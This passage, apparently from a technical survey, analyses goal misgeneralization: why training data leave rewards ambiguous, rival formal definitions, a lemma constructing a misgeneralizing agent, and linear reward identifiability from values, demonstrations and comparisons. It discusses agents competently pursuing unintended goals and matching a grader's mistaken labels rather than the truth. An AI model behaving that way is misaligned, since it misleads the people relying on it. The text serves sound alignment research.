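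Skalse and colleagues prove that the expected values such goals assign in deployment can differ by any amount. For any action whose probabilities differ between training and deployment, and any number, some redistributed reward gives that action the correct expected value in training and the chosen number in deployment. This is possible because each set of probabilities gives one linear equation for the rewards, and the equations from two different sets always have a common solution. With a reward of −123.875 for the coin and 124.875 for the gem, the chest is still worth 0.5 in training, but it is worth 100 in the new place. The result requires rewards that can vary with the next state, since a reward that depends only on the current state and the action cannot be redistributed.

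Skalse and colleagues give a general criterion for when ambiguity is harmless. Let $f(R)$ be what the data reveal about a goal $R$, and let $g(R)$ be what the designer needs from it, such as a best policy in deployment. The data are sufficient if

$$f(\tilde R)=f(R)\ \Rightarrow\ g(\tilde R)=g(R)$$

for all pairs of goals. A goal that passes the test in use but calls for a different policy in some situation the agent can reach breaks this condition. Whether the result is a nuisance or a disaster depends on how much the different policy costs.

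*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* defines the costly case. A goal $\tilde R$ *substantially diverges* from $R$ if, on some distribution $\Lambda$ of situations, whether or not training included it, every policy that is best for $\tilde R$ does far worse under $R$ than the best available:

$$V^{R}(\tilde\pi;\Lambda)\ll\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)\quad\text{for every }\tilde\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\Lambda)$$

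If the only coin is moved behind the green door, "red or blue door" diverges substantially from the coin goal, because all its best policies earn 0 when 1 was available. "Any door" does not, because one of its best policies is to open the green door, and the definition requires all of them to do badly. For the same reason, a constant goal falls outside the definition, even though it allows any behaviour, including the worst.

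Abdel Sadek and colleagues replace "every" in this definition with "some", and the sign $\ll$ with a number. They call a level *possibly C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy has a regret of more than $C$ under the intended goal. With "any door" as the proxy, the original hall already meets this definition for any $C$ below 1, since a policy that opens the green door there forfeits the coin. The looser definition suits a worst-case guarantee, while the stricter one identifies goals that are sure to make a competent agent do badly on the intended goal.

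*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes a similar hypothetical case, in which an agent learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether pieces of code are correct. All the training labels are right, so "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" have the same best policies in training. They have different best policies on code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice. An agent that matches the engineer will be wrong every time if all the new code is of that kind, and one time in a hundred if one piece in a hundred is. The goals count as substantially divergent in either case, because one bad distribution is enough, so the definition doesn't measure how often the divergence will do harm in practice.

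### Agents that are only nearly optimal

The same-optima, agent and one-way tests rely on exact optimality, and real training does not reach it. Training runs for a limited time with limited computing power, and the agent that comes out is at best close to optimal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this by supposing that training can return any policy whose average return falls within a margin $\varepsilon$ of the best:

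$$\Pi_\varepsilon(R,\Lambda)=\{\pi:\ V^{R}(\pi;\Lambda)\ge\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\Lambda)-\varepsilon\}$$

When $\varepsilon=0$, this is the set of optimal policies. As $\varepsilon$ grows, the set includes more policies, and training rules out fewer goals.

A goal can fail on rare levels without being ruled out by training. Suppose that 99% of training levels are halls like the first, and that in the other 1% the only coin is behind the green door. Always opening the red door earns 0.99 on average, against 1 for the best policy. The rare levels eliminate "red door" if $\varepsilon$ is 0, but not if it is 0.01 or more. The concept learner that tolerated errors on 3% of CoinRun levels kept "reach the end" for the same reason, but its designer chose that tolerance, whereas nobody chooses $\varepsilon$ or knows it exactly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues base a theorem about standard training on this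 effect.

A goal can also be consistent with training even if it slightly lowers the return on every level. Suppose a coin is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.999, and the quickest route takes 100 steps. An agent that touches a gem first takes 110 steps, so its return is 0.896 instead of 0.905. "Touch the gem, then take the coin" is the wrong goal on every training level, but it still counts as consistent if the margin allows returns up to 0.01 below the best. Adding rare cases would not help, because the evidence against the goal is weak but already present in every episode.

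We can relax the agent test in the same way, by accepting any goal under which the agent's regret is at most $\varepsilon$, rather than only goals for which its behaviour is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does this for several demonstrators at once. It gives each demonstrator its own margin between 0 and 1, finds the goals that fit each one, and takes the intersection, much as Hirsh merges version spaces. Under a condition on coverage, adding a demonstrator is guaranteed to shrink the set without excluding the goals the method is meant to recover.

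Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure the shortfall with the intended goal, so rescaling the proxy makes no difference. The relaxed agent test measures it with the candidate goal, so the result depends on the scale of that goal's rewards. An agent that opens the red door has a regret of 1 under "green door", whose rewards are (0, 0, 1). If the rewards shrink to (0, 0, 0.01), the regret is 0.01 and the goal passes at $\varepsilon=0.01$, although it favours the same behaviour. Any goal could pass this way unless all goals are first put on a common scale, for instance by giving the best policy a return of 1 and the worst a return of 0. Constant goals can't be scaled like this because their best and worst returns are equal, so they need a separate rule.

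A margin also makes the second-best policies matter. Suppose the doors hide a gold coin, a silver coin and nothing, and the intended rewards are (1, 0.99, 0). A goal with rewards (1, 0, 0.99) has the same optimal policy, so it passes the same-optima test. But an agent that comes within 0.01 of the best reward under this second goal may well open the door with nothing behind it, which earns 0 under the intended rewards. Skalse and colleagues suggest that, since practical algorithms often miss the optimum, it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies, not only the top.

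## Defining goal misgeneralization with the set

The set of consistent goals describes what training leaves open. Goal misgeneralization is a particular agent's behaviour in a new situation, so a definition must also say how to judge that behaviour. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) says a policy misgeneralizes its goal if, on a new distribution, it competently pursues a high-level goal that its designers did not intend. The paper separates this from incompetence because the remedies differ. If an agent plans with a model of its world, a better model should make it less incompetent. But if its estimate of reward is biased, a better model may only help it pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

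The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term goal misgeneralization more loosely, for a model that draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. That description would also fit an agent that gets stuck because it learned something false. The formal definitions are stricter, but they differ on what it takes to pursue a goal, what counts as competence and how poorly the agent must perform on the intended goal. Even the CoinRun agent that runs past a moved coin can meet one definition but not another.

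### Better explained as an agent than as a device

Langosco and colleagues start from a run of the policy in the new environment, the sequence $\tau$ of its states and actions, and compare two explanations of it. The idea comes from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. An *agent* is a system described by a goal it pursues, and a *device* is a system described by a rule that maps inputs to actions. Each explanation gives the run a probability:

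$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The weights $\eta_{\text{agt}}$ and $\eta_{\text{dev}}$ are the probabilities we assign to each goal and device before seeing the run. The device likelihood $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)$ is the probability that rule $d$ produces $\tau$ in the environment. The agent likelihood $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)$ depends on how we assume an agent pursuing $R$ behaves. It is often taken to be proportional to $\exp(R(\tau))$, where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of the run, so runs with higher reward are exponentially more probable but low-reward runs remain possible. Another option is to train a learning algorithm on $R$ and measure how often it produces $\tau$, but Langosco and colleagues call this intractable in practice.

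By their definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its runs in the new environment. If agents and devices were equally probable beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent}\mid\tau)=\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)+p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

and the inequality says that this probability exceeds one half. The same calculation gives each goal a new weight, proportional to $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$. The result resembles a version space in which goals have degrees of membership.

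Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid with runs generated by rule. Runs that took the shortest path to the goal's old position after the goal had moved had a negative log-likelihood of 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture, which puts the probability of "agent" at 0.9999. Runs that wandered at random until they happened on a memorized path had values of 72 and 69, respectively, and the probability fell to 0.067. The test therefore separates the clear cases, but the runs did not come from trained networks, and the group did not compute the mixtures for CoinRun. They concede that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

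Whether a behavior counts as goal misgeneralization depends heavily on the choice of candidates. Suppose a bare 20-by-20 grid replaces a CoinRun level, the coin has moved to the middle, and the agent walks 19 steps along the bottom row from the left-hand corner to the right. The candidate goals are "reach this square" for each of the 400 squares, all equally probable, and an agent always takes a shortest path, choosing at random between equally good moves. Only the bottom right square makes this walk certain, and the others make it impossible or nearly so, so $p_{\text{agt}}$ is about 1/400. If the devices are four rules of the form "always go right", one for each direction, $p_{\text{dev}}$ is 1/4. This is about 100 times $p_{\text{agt}}$, so the walk is attributed to a device and there is no goal to misgeneralize. If a block in the bottom row makes the agent walk around it, none of the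 four rules can produce the path, so $p_{\text{dev}}$ drops to zero and the agent has misgeneralized.

The real CoinRun character, which runs right and jumps over things in its way, is open to the same dispute. A rule such as "run right, and jump if something is in the way" might describe it well, and the verdict would depend on whether the observer had included such rules and how much weight they had. Orseau and colleagues accept this and present their probability as subjective. They place the thermostat on the borderline because both descriptions of it are about equally simple. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further, concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that such scores only indicate how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right about the scores, but they can still be useful, because two researchers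 who agree on the candidate descriptions and their weights will reach the same verdict.

### Able to do one task, doing another

Shah and colleagues wanted a definition that applies to any learning system, with or without reinforcement learning. They start with a learned function and a score for its outputs on the training data. The function is *capable* of a task in some setting if people can tune it to do the task well there quickly, compared with learning the task from scratch. Tuning might mean rewriting a prompt or training briefly on a little more data. The function's behaviour is *consistent* with a goal if it already does the corresponding task well, with no tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs if, in the test setting, the function is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. The definition does not require the function to represent a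 goal internally.

One of their examples involves no reward. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as "x + y − 3". Each sample had exactly two unknowns, whose values the model had to ask for. When a test expression had no unknowns, the model still asked a question, such as "What's 6?", before answering. The ten samples fit both the goal of asking only for missing values and the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

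When the coin is moved, the CoinRun agent's behaviour is consistent with "reach the end" but not with "take the coin". Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether the agent is capable of taking the coin depends on whether quick tuning would teach it to. For their own examples, they ask only that the system visibly keep clear skills in the new setting, which is easier to check but can give a different answer. Suppose the coin lies on a ledge that takes a kind of jump the route to the wall never required, and quick tuning would not teach that jump. By Shah and colleagues' definition, this is a failure of capability. Langosco and colleagues do not ask whether the agent could have got the coin, so for them it can still be goal misgeneralization.

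*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) suggests that goal failures may be hard to distinguish from capability failures outside toy settings, because a wrong goal may itself cause a capability failure. It adds that systems that fail in both ways are unlikely to be deployed, which would make systems that fail only in their goals the ones to worry about.

### Optimal for one goal, then for another

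*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* replaces tuning and likelihoods with exact optimality. Here an agent is a map $\Gamma$ that takes any distribution $\Lambda$ of situations and returns a policy $\Gamma(\Lambda)$. It is *robustly capable* for a goal on a set of distributions if the policy it returns for each of them is optimal for that goal. Let $R$ be the training objective and $\mathcal S$ the set of training distributions. The agent misgeneralizes on a new set $\tilde{\mathcal S}$ if it meets two conditions:

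1. On every $\Lambda$ in $\mathcal S$, it is optimal for $R$.
2. On every $\Lambda$ in $\tilde{\mathcal S}$, it is optimal for some other goal $\tilde R$ and "very suboptimal" for $R$.

An ideal CoinRun agent that always takes the quickest route to the wall satisfies both conditions if the coin in the new levels is well off that route. Actual networks do not satisfy both, because none is exactly optimal on its training levels.

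Read literally, the condition on new distributions also counts plain incompetence as goal misgeneralization. Every policy is optimal for a constant goal, so an agent that walks in circles when the coin moves is optimal for "some other goal". Ruling out constant goals is not enough, because the agent that got stuck near the top of the map when Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down is optimal for "stay near the top of the map". The condition is meant to exclude failures of capability, but it can do so only if the definition limits which goals count, as a hypothesis class does in concept learning. Langosco and colleagues rely on a prior over goals and a rival explanation of the behavior as that of a device, while Shah and colleagues ask in their examples for a "non-trivial task" on which the system is nearly optimal.

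| Definition | How it ascribes a goal | What it requires of capability | What counts as failing the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues | goals explain the test runs better than devices do, given the priors | nothing beyond goal-directed behaviour | "low" test reward, with no figure |
| Shah and colleagues | the system does some task well without tuning | quick tuning would produce the intended behaviour | not doing the intended task well, with no figure |
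| *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* | the policies are optimal for some goal | exact optimality for $R$ in training and for $\tilde R$ afterwards | a return "very" far below the best, written $\ll$ |

### From an ambiguous training set to a misgeneralizing agent

An advantage of the stricter definition is that it can be used in proofs. Lemma 1 of the paper connects it to the set of consistent goals. A *training strategy* consists of an objective, a way of sampling data from the available distributions and an algorithm that returns an agent. Suppose that the strategy may return any agent that is robustly capable for $R$ on $\mathcal S$, and that some goal $\tilde R$ passes the same-optima test on $\mathcal S$ and substantially diverges from $R$. Then the strategy may return an agent that misgeneralizes.

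The proof constructs the agent:

1. Let $\Gamma_M$ be an agent that returns an optimal policy for $\tilde R$ on every distribution, inside and outside $\mathcal S$.
2. On any $\Lambda$ in $\mathcal S$, the goals $R$ and $\tilde R$ have the same optimal policies. The policy $\Gamma_M(\Lambda)$ is therefore optimal for $R$ too, and $\Gamma_M$ is robustly capable for $R$ on $\mathcal S$.
3. Because $\tilde R$ substantially diverges from $R$, there is a distribution $\tilde\Lambda$ on which every optimal policy for $\tilde R$ is very suboptimal for $R$. It cannot belong to $\mathcal S$, where the optimal policies for $\tilde R$ are also optimal for $R$.
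4. On $\tilde\Lambda$, the agent $\Gamma_M$ is optimal for $\tilde R$ and hence very suboptimal for $R$. With step 2, this makes it a misgeneralizing agent.
5. The strategy may return any agent that is robustly capable for $R$ on $\mathcal S$, and $\Gamma_M$ is one of them.

In CoinRun, $R$ is $R_{\text{coin}}$, $\tilde R$ is $R_{\text{end}}$, and $\mathcal S$ contains only levels with the coin beside the wall. $\Gamma_M$ heads for the wall on every level, and $\tilde\Lambda$ is a distribution of levels where the coin is away from every quickest route to the wall.

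The paper explains that "may" in step 5 means the algorithm could return either agent, as far as the developers know. The lemma therefore gives no probability for the bad outcome, and it holds whether training returns $\Gamma_M$ in half of all runs or in one run in a billion. If the developers knew that their algorithm always settled such ties in favour of the coin, the premise would be false and the lemma would not apply. Abdel Sadek and colleagues likewise say that their theorem concerns the possibility of misgeneralization and does not account for inductive bias.

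The premise is also very permissive. Robust capability on $\mathcal S$ puts no limit on what an agent does elsewhere, so the strategy may return an agent that takes the coin on every training level and avoids it on all others. This agent is optimal for $R$ on $\mathcal S$ and for "avoid the coin" outside it, so it satisfies the definition even without any ambiguity between goals. With ambiguity, a single goal can explain the agent's behaviour both on $\mathcal S$ and outside it. That case is surely more worrying, because training doesn't have to produce a special switch between goals.

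Goal misgeneralization does not require exact ambiguity either. In *Monster Gridworld*, a game that Shah and colleagues built, an agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Picking up a shield earns nothing, but a shield destroys the next monster that attacks. They trained an agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes. After destroying the monsters, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Training did contain evidence against "prefer shields", since the agent was rewarded for apples and never for shields, but preferring shields made little difference to the training score.

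The paper that proves the lemma applies it to graders like the engineer whose labels on code were all correct in training. A strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may return one that gives the grader's answer even where the grader is wrong. A companion theorem covers graders who make mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict. Under some conditions on the environment, *every* robustly capable agent then gives the grader's answer instead of its own best guess. The training reward favours that behaviour, so inductive bias doesn't decide between the two.

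### How low is low reward?

Armstrong and colleagues tested a standard CoinRun agent that took the moved coin less often than their coin-seeking agent, but slightly more often than random moves and jumps to the right. Whether that counts as "low reward" depends on the comparison, and the definitions don't specify which comparison to use.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that earlier work lacks a suitable reference point for low reward. Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not low reward. Shah and colleagues plot a random policy beside two of their agents but give no formal reference value. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem that yields a policy whose return under the intended goal is more than $\beta C$ below the best, where $\beta$ is the share of distinguishing levels in deployment and $C$ is the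 regret that defines such a level. This measures the shortfall from an optimal policy, but Marklund and colleagues object that an agent can fall well short of the optimum and still do good. The worst possible return is also a poor reference point, since only a malicious agent would aim for it.

They propose two other reference values. The *baseline value* $V^{\emptyset}$ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$ is the expected return of a sequence of states that is independent of human preferences and comes from the simplest possible distribution, meaning the one that the shortest program describes. For a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $V$ is *$\eta$-catastrophic* if

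$$V\le\eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

At $\eta=0$, this only means that the agent did no better than if it had been absent. At $\eta=1$, the agent has wiped out everything that made the existing state better than an arbitrary one. In their example on a 48-by-48 grid, human activity has brought the state close to a desirable square and continues to improve it. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so any performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. They also imagine a player who has built a city over a long time in Minecraft. A world of random blocks would be a catastrophe for that player, though not as bad as a city full of things the player detests.

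*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe (2026)*, an earlier paper by the same group, let the threshold lie anywhere in a range below the value of the present state. The new definition ties the scale to two fixed points, but the shortest program depends on the programming language, and the argument that simple distributions are bad is informal. The definition also averages over the designer's uncertainty about the world and about their own preferences. It therefore applies to a way of designing agents, whereas the definitions of goal misgeneralization apply to a single trained policy.

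When the coin is moved, an agent that never touches it has failed completely but has done no harm, in the sense of doing worse than if nobody had played. If nobody plays the level, nobody takes the coin, so the baseline value is zero. CoinRun has no negative rewards, so no agent can score below that. The orthogonal value therefore cannot be below the baseline, although the proposed scale requires it to be. The agent that followed a misleading bot through the coloured spheres did do harm in this sense, because repeated penalties took its value below the zero that would have come from leaving it switched off. A definition of goal misgeneralization could add Marklund and colleagues' measure of harm as a further condition, but this would not settle when a coin-seeking agent has missed too many coins.

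### Mixed goals and goals that the test cannot separate

The definitions differ most clearly when the agent seems to pursue a mix of two goals. Shah and colleagues describe the goals that fit the short Monster Gridworld episodes as a spectrum, from "prefer shields only while there are monsters" to "always prefer shields". On long episodes, their agent's behavior fell somewhere in the middle. It gathered more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes, but it did not ignore apples. Their definition covers this case because "collect apples and shields" counts as a task, and how well an agent does it is a matter of degree. A definition that requires exact optimality fits the case poorly. One could look for a reward that values a shield at some fraction of an apple, but the agent would have to be perfectly optimal for it.

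Langosco and colleagues found a similar mixture in a maze where an agent earns reward for opening chests and uses up a key on each one. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and testing had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of its own keys at the edge of the screen. They describe the goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests". If the candidate goals were only "keys" and "chests", their formula would have to count each departure from a single goal as a random error, which lowers $p_{\text{agt}}$ and could shift the result towards "device". Orseau and colleagues partly address this problem with a prior that lets an agent change goals during a run, with a probability that shrinks as the run goes on,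 but Langosco and colleagues left it out of their grid calculation.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) handles half-hearted pursuit differently. For each level of return an agent could attain on a given goal, the method finds the most random policy that attains it, then selects whichever of these policies best predicts the observed behaviour. An agent that pursues a goal weakly can therefore still count as pursuing it. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the method gives a score of zero to any goal the agent cannot affect, which rules out constant goals.

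A test that exposes the wrong goal may still leave several goals that fit the agent's behaviour. When the CoinRun agent runs past the coin to an ordinary end wall, its behaviour fits "reach the wall", "move right" and "go where the coin used to be". This can count as misgeneralization under all three definitions without settling which goal the agent has, because Langosco and colleagues sum over goals, Shah and colleagues expressly allow several test goals, and the definition by optimality requires only that some goal exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the agent as heading for the coin's original location, but the agent ran straight through the wall whenever Langosco and colleagues made that possible.

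Rajcic and Søgaard extend the difficulty with the example of a mouse that runs to a piece of cheese. The mouse may want this cheese or any cheese, and it may want to eat it now or only to have it. All of these goals fit the same run. Tests can rule out some of them, as training did, but each test covers only some situations. The intended goal can also remain consistent with a test by luck. If the moved coin lies on the agent's path to the wall and the agent picks it up, its behaviour in that level fits the intended goal, so by the definition of Shah and colleagues it has not misgeneralized there.

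## Linear reward models and correlated features

When a goal is a weighted sum of known features, the goals that fit the training data form a simple geometric shape, and one can calculate exactly what it contains. A *feature* is a number that describes a state, such as 1 if the agent has reached the coin and 0 if it has not. Let $\phi(s)$ be the list of a state's $d$ features, and let $w$ hold one weight for each. The goal is then

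$$R(s)=w\cdot\phi(s)=w_1\phi_1(s)+\dots+w_d\phi_d(s)$$

The learner knows the features and must find the weights, so every goal is a point in a $d$-dimensional space. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the model is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature can be any nonlinear function of the state. We assume for now that the features include everything the intended goal depends on, and write $w^*$ for the intended weights.

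### What exact rewards leave open

Suppose training visits $n$ states and supplies the exact reward for each. Let $\Phi$ be the $n \times d$ matrix whose rows are the feature vectors of these states, and let $r$ be the vector of their rewards. A goal with weights $w$ passes the equal-rewards test on these states if $\Phi w=r$.

The intended weights satisfy this equation. If some other $w$ does too, then subtracting one equation from the other gives $\Phi(w-w^*)=0$. The difference between the two goals therefore lies in the *null space* of $\Phi$, the set of all vectors $v$ with $\Phi v=0$. Adding any such $v$ to $w^*$ gives another solution, so the version space is

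$$\{w:\Phi w=r\}=\{w^*+v:\Phi v=0\}$$

Its dimension is $d$ minus the *rank* of $\Phi$, which is the largest number of rows one can pick so that none is a weighted sum of the others. Ten million training states leave the same set as ten of them if the rest add no new independent row.

The training data determine the reward of a new state $s$ exactly when $\phi(s)$ lies in the *span* of the training feature vectors, meaning that it is a weighted sum of them. If $\phi(s)=\sum_i a_i\phi(s_i)$, every consistent goal gives $s$ the reward $\sum_i a_i r_i$. If $\phi(s)$ is outside the span, it has a nonzero part $v$ perpendicular to every training feature vector. Then $\Phi v=0$, so $w^*+tv$ fits the data for every number $t$. Adding $tv$ to $w^*$ changes the reward of $s$ by $t\,|v|^2$, which can be any amount.

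Take two features, $c$ for having reached the coin and $e$ for having reached the end of the level. In ordinary CoinRun training both are 0 or both are 1. A state with neither earns 0 whatever the weights are, and the state with both earns 1, so all the data come down to one equation:

$$w_c+w_e=1$$

With two features and a rank of 1, the goals that fit the training distribution form a line. The reward for a coin in the middle of the level is $w_c$, which can be any number.

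| Weights $(w_c,w_e)$ | Coin at the end | Coin in the middle | End without the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| (101, −100) | 1 | 101 | −100 |

The first two rows are the familiar "coin" and "end". The other three have no counterpart among the conjunctions that candidate elimination searched, and two of them give negative reward for something the agent did in every successful episode. Every point on the line fits the training data, so which one is learned depends on inductive bias.

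Training can determine the reward of a state it never included. Add a third feature $g$ for having touched a gem, and suppose that training also contains a coin at the end with a gem, again worth 1. The feature vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) have rank 2, and the null space is the line spanned by (1, −1, 0). A gem alone has the vector (0, 0, 1), which is the second training vector minus the first, so its reward must be 0, although no training episode had a gem without a coin. The reward for a gem with a coin in the middle, (1, 0, 1), is still undetermined. These results depend on the reward being linear in the features. If gems had value only when no coin was available, the answer of 0 for a gem alone would be wrong.

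### Features that nearly always occur together

Real training data seldom keep two features together without exception, and real rewards are often noisy. Suppose each observed reward is $w\cdot\phi(s)$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Rescale $c$ and $e$ so that each has mean 0 and variance 1, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. The standard estimate is *least squares*, which picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. For a large number of samples $n$, the variances of the estimated difference and sum are

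$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w_c-\hat w_e)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1-\rho)}\qquad\operatorname{Var}(\hat w_c+\hat w_e)=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n(1+\rho)}$$

The formulas are easy to check when each rescaled feature is $+1$ in half of the samples and $-1$ in the other half. The features then have opposite signs in a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of the samples. Apart from noise, the reward is $\pm(w_c-w_e)$ in those samples and $\pm(w_c+w_e)$ in the rest. The estimate of $w_c-w_e$ is therefore an average of $n(1-\rho)/2$ noisy measurements, and the first formula gives the variance of that average. The samples in which the features agree don't affect this estimate.

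At $\rho=0.98$, the features disagree in 1% of samples, and the variance of the estimated difference between the weights is $1.98/0.02=99$ times that of their estimated sum. With $\sigma=1$, about 101 samples give the sum a standard error of 0.1. Estimating the difference equally precisely takes 10,000 samples, because only the 100 or so in which the features disagree give information about it. At $\rho=0.999$ it takes 200,000. The number grows without limit as $\rho$ approaches 1, where the difference lies in the null space. When $\rho$ is just below 1, the goals that fit about equally well form a thin ellipse around the true weights. At $\rho=0.98$ the ellipse is about ten times as long as it is wide, and along its length the weight on coin rises as the weight on end falls.

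Ordinary testing barely detects an error in that direction. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and the learner's are (0, 1). At $\rho=0.98$ the learner's mean squared error is $2-2\rho=0.04$, while the reward has a variance of 1. The learner therefore explains 96% of the variance in reward on fresh samples from the training distribution, even though all its weight is on the wrong feature.

### Evidence from behaviour

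Often nobody supplies reward values, and a learner has only the choices of a demonstrator to go on. The linear form helps here too, because the return of a policy depends on the policy through one vector only. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted amounts of each feature that it collects on average:

$$\mu_\pi=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\phi(s_t)\Big],\qquad V^R(\pi)=w\cdot\mu_\pi$$

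If the demonstrator's policy is optimal and has feature expectations $\mu^*$, then for every alternative policy with feature expectations $\mu'$

$$w\cdot(\mu^*-\mu')\ge0$$

Each alternative rules out the weights on one side of a plane through the origin and leaves a half-space. The intersection of these half-spaces is a *cone*, which means it contains every positive multiple of each member and the sum of any two members. Brown and Niekum credit this description to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and call the cone the *behavioural equivalence class* of the policy. Checking whether $w$ is in the cone is the linear form of the agent test, with the demonstrator in place of the trained agent.

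They work through a grid of six cells, white or grey, where the agent walks to an exit in the top left corner. The full optimal policy shows that both colours have negative weights and that grey is bad enough to justify a detour around it. A single demonstration may show less, and one of theirs shows only that neither weight is positive and that grey is no better than white, so the two weights could still be equal. A demonstration that starts in the top right corner, where the detour begins, gives the same cone of weights as the full policy.

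The cone of goals that fit an agent's choices is larger than the set that fits the reward values. Suppose the agent goes to a coin beside the end wall when it could have stood still. This choice implies $w_c+w_e\ge0$, which restricts the goal to half the plane, while the reward value restricts it to a line. Next, the agent starts midway between a coin and the end, where reaching either finishes the level, and it takes the coin. This implies $w_c\ge w_e$. Together, the two choices restrict the goal to a quarter of the plane, while reward values of 1 and 1 from the same episodes would fix it at (1, 0). The goal (1, 0.9) is still in the cone, but at $\gamma=0.999$ an agent with that goal goes to the end instead of the coin once the coin is at least 106 steps farther away.

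Goals that pass the equal-rewards test have the same optimal policies, so every goal that fits the reward values is in the cone, provided the alternatives don't lead to states with unobserved rewards, as they did in the hall with three doors. The cone also contains goals that don't fit the values, including every other positive multiple of $w^*$ and the goal with all weights zero. One exact reward value can lower the dimension of the set by one, while a single inequality removes part of the set without lowering its dimension.

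The cone becomes flat, however, when the demonstrator uses two equally good actions in the same state, because each must be at least as good as the other and the two inequalities together form an equation. Brown and Niekum show that Cakmak and Lopes's earlier method for choosing informative demonstrations fails in this case. That method measured the remaining uncertainty by the volume of the cone, which it estimated from random points. A flat cone has no volume, so the method stops and reports no uncertainty, even though a space of goals with one fewer dimension may remain.

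### Comparisons, corrections and emergency stops

People can also choose between two recorded runs, correct a run, or halt it. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, treat each of these as a half-space of the same form, defined by subtracting the feature total of the rejected run from that of the preferred one. For example, an emergency stop ranks staying put at the point of the halt above what the agent would have done next.

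With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest set of possible weights in the grid, because one demonstration is ranked above many alternatives at once, while each piece of any other kind of feedback supplies one inequality. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest set, because they can rank any two runs, including two bad ones, while a demonstration only ranks the best run above others from the same starting point. The choice of pairs matters too. In a maze with lava, random comparisons did worse than emergency stops, because two random runs rarely differed in whether they touched lava, while people tend to press the stop button just before the agent touches it.

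Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback from a single environment may not determine $w^*$. All such feedback concerns differences between the feature totals of runs possible in that environment. If these differences don't span the whole space, adding to $w^*$ a vector perpendicular to all of them leaves every answer unchanged. Feedback from a second environment whose runs differ in the direction of that vector can distinguish the original goal from the altered one. In levels where the coin is always beside the wall, all the differences are multiples of (1, 1), so any number of comparisons shows only that $w_c+w_e$ is positive.

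Noise can make choices more informative. In the usual model of noisy choice, the *Boltzmann* or *Bradley–Terry* model, a person picks run A over run B with a probability that depends on how much better A is:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(g_A-g_B)}}$$

Here $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the returns of the runs and $\beta$ measures how consistent the person is. If $\beta=1$ and people pick A 73% of the time, A's return must be about 1 higher. A perfectly consistent person would pick A every time, so we couldn't tell from their choices whether A was better by 1 or by 100. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) restates a result by Skalse and colleagues that the choice probabilities for all pairs of runs determine every return up to one added constant.

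Similarly, when demonstrators choose better actions more often but don't always choose the best, their behaviour determines the reward function up to potential-based shaping, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. Assuming the reward is linear in the features can remove this ambiguity. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions about the demonstrator, behaviour determines the reward uniquely if no nonzero weighted sum of the features is a shaping term. Its version of the condition also covers safety constraints. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that using fewer features makes the reward easier to identify.

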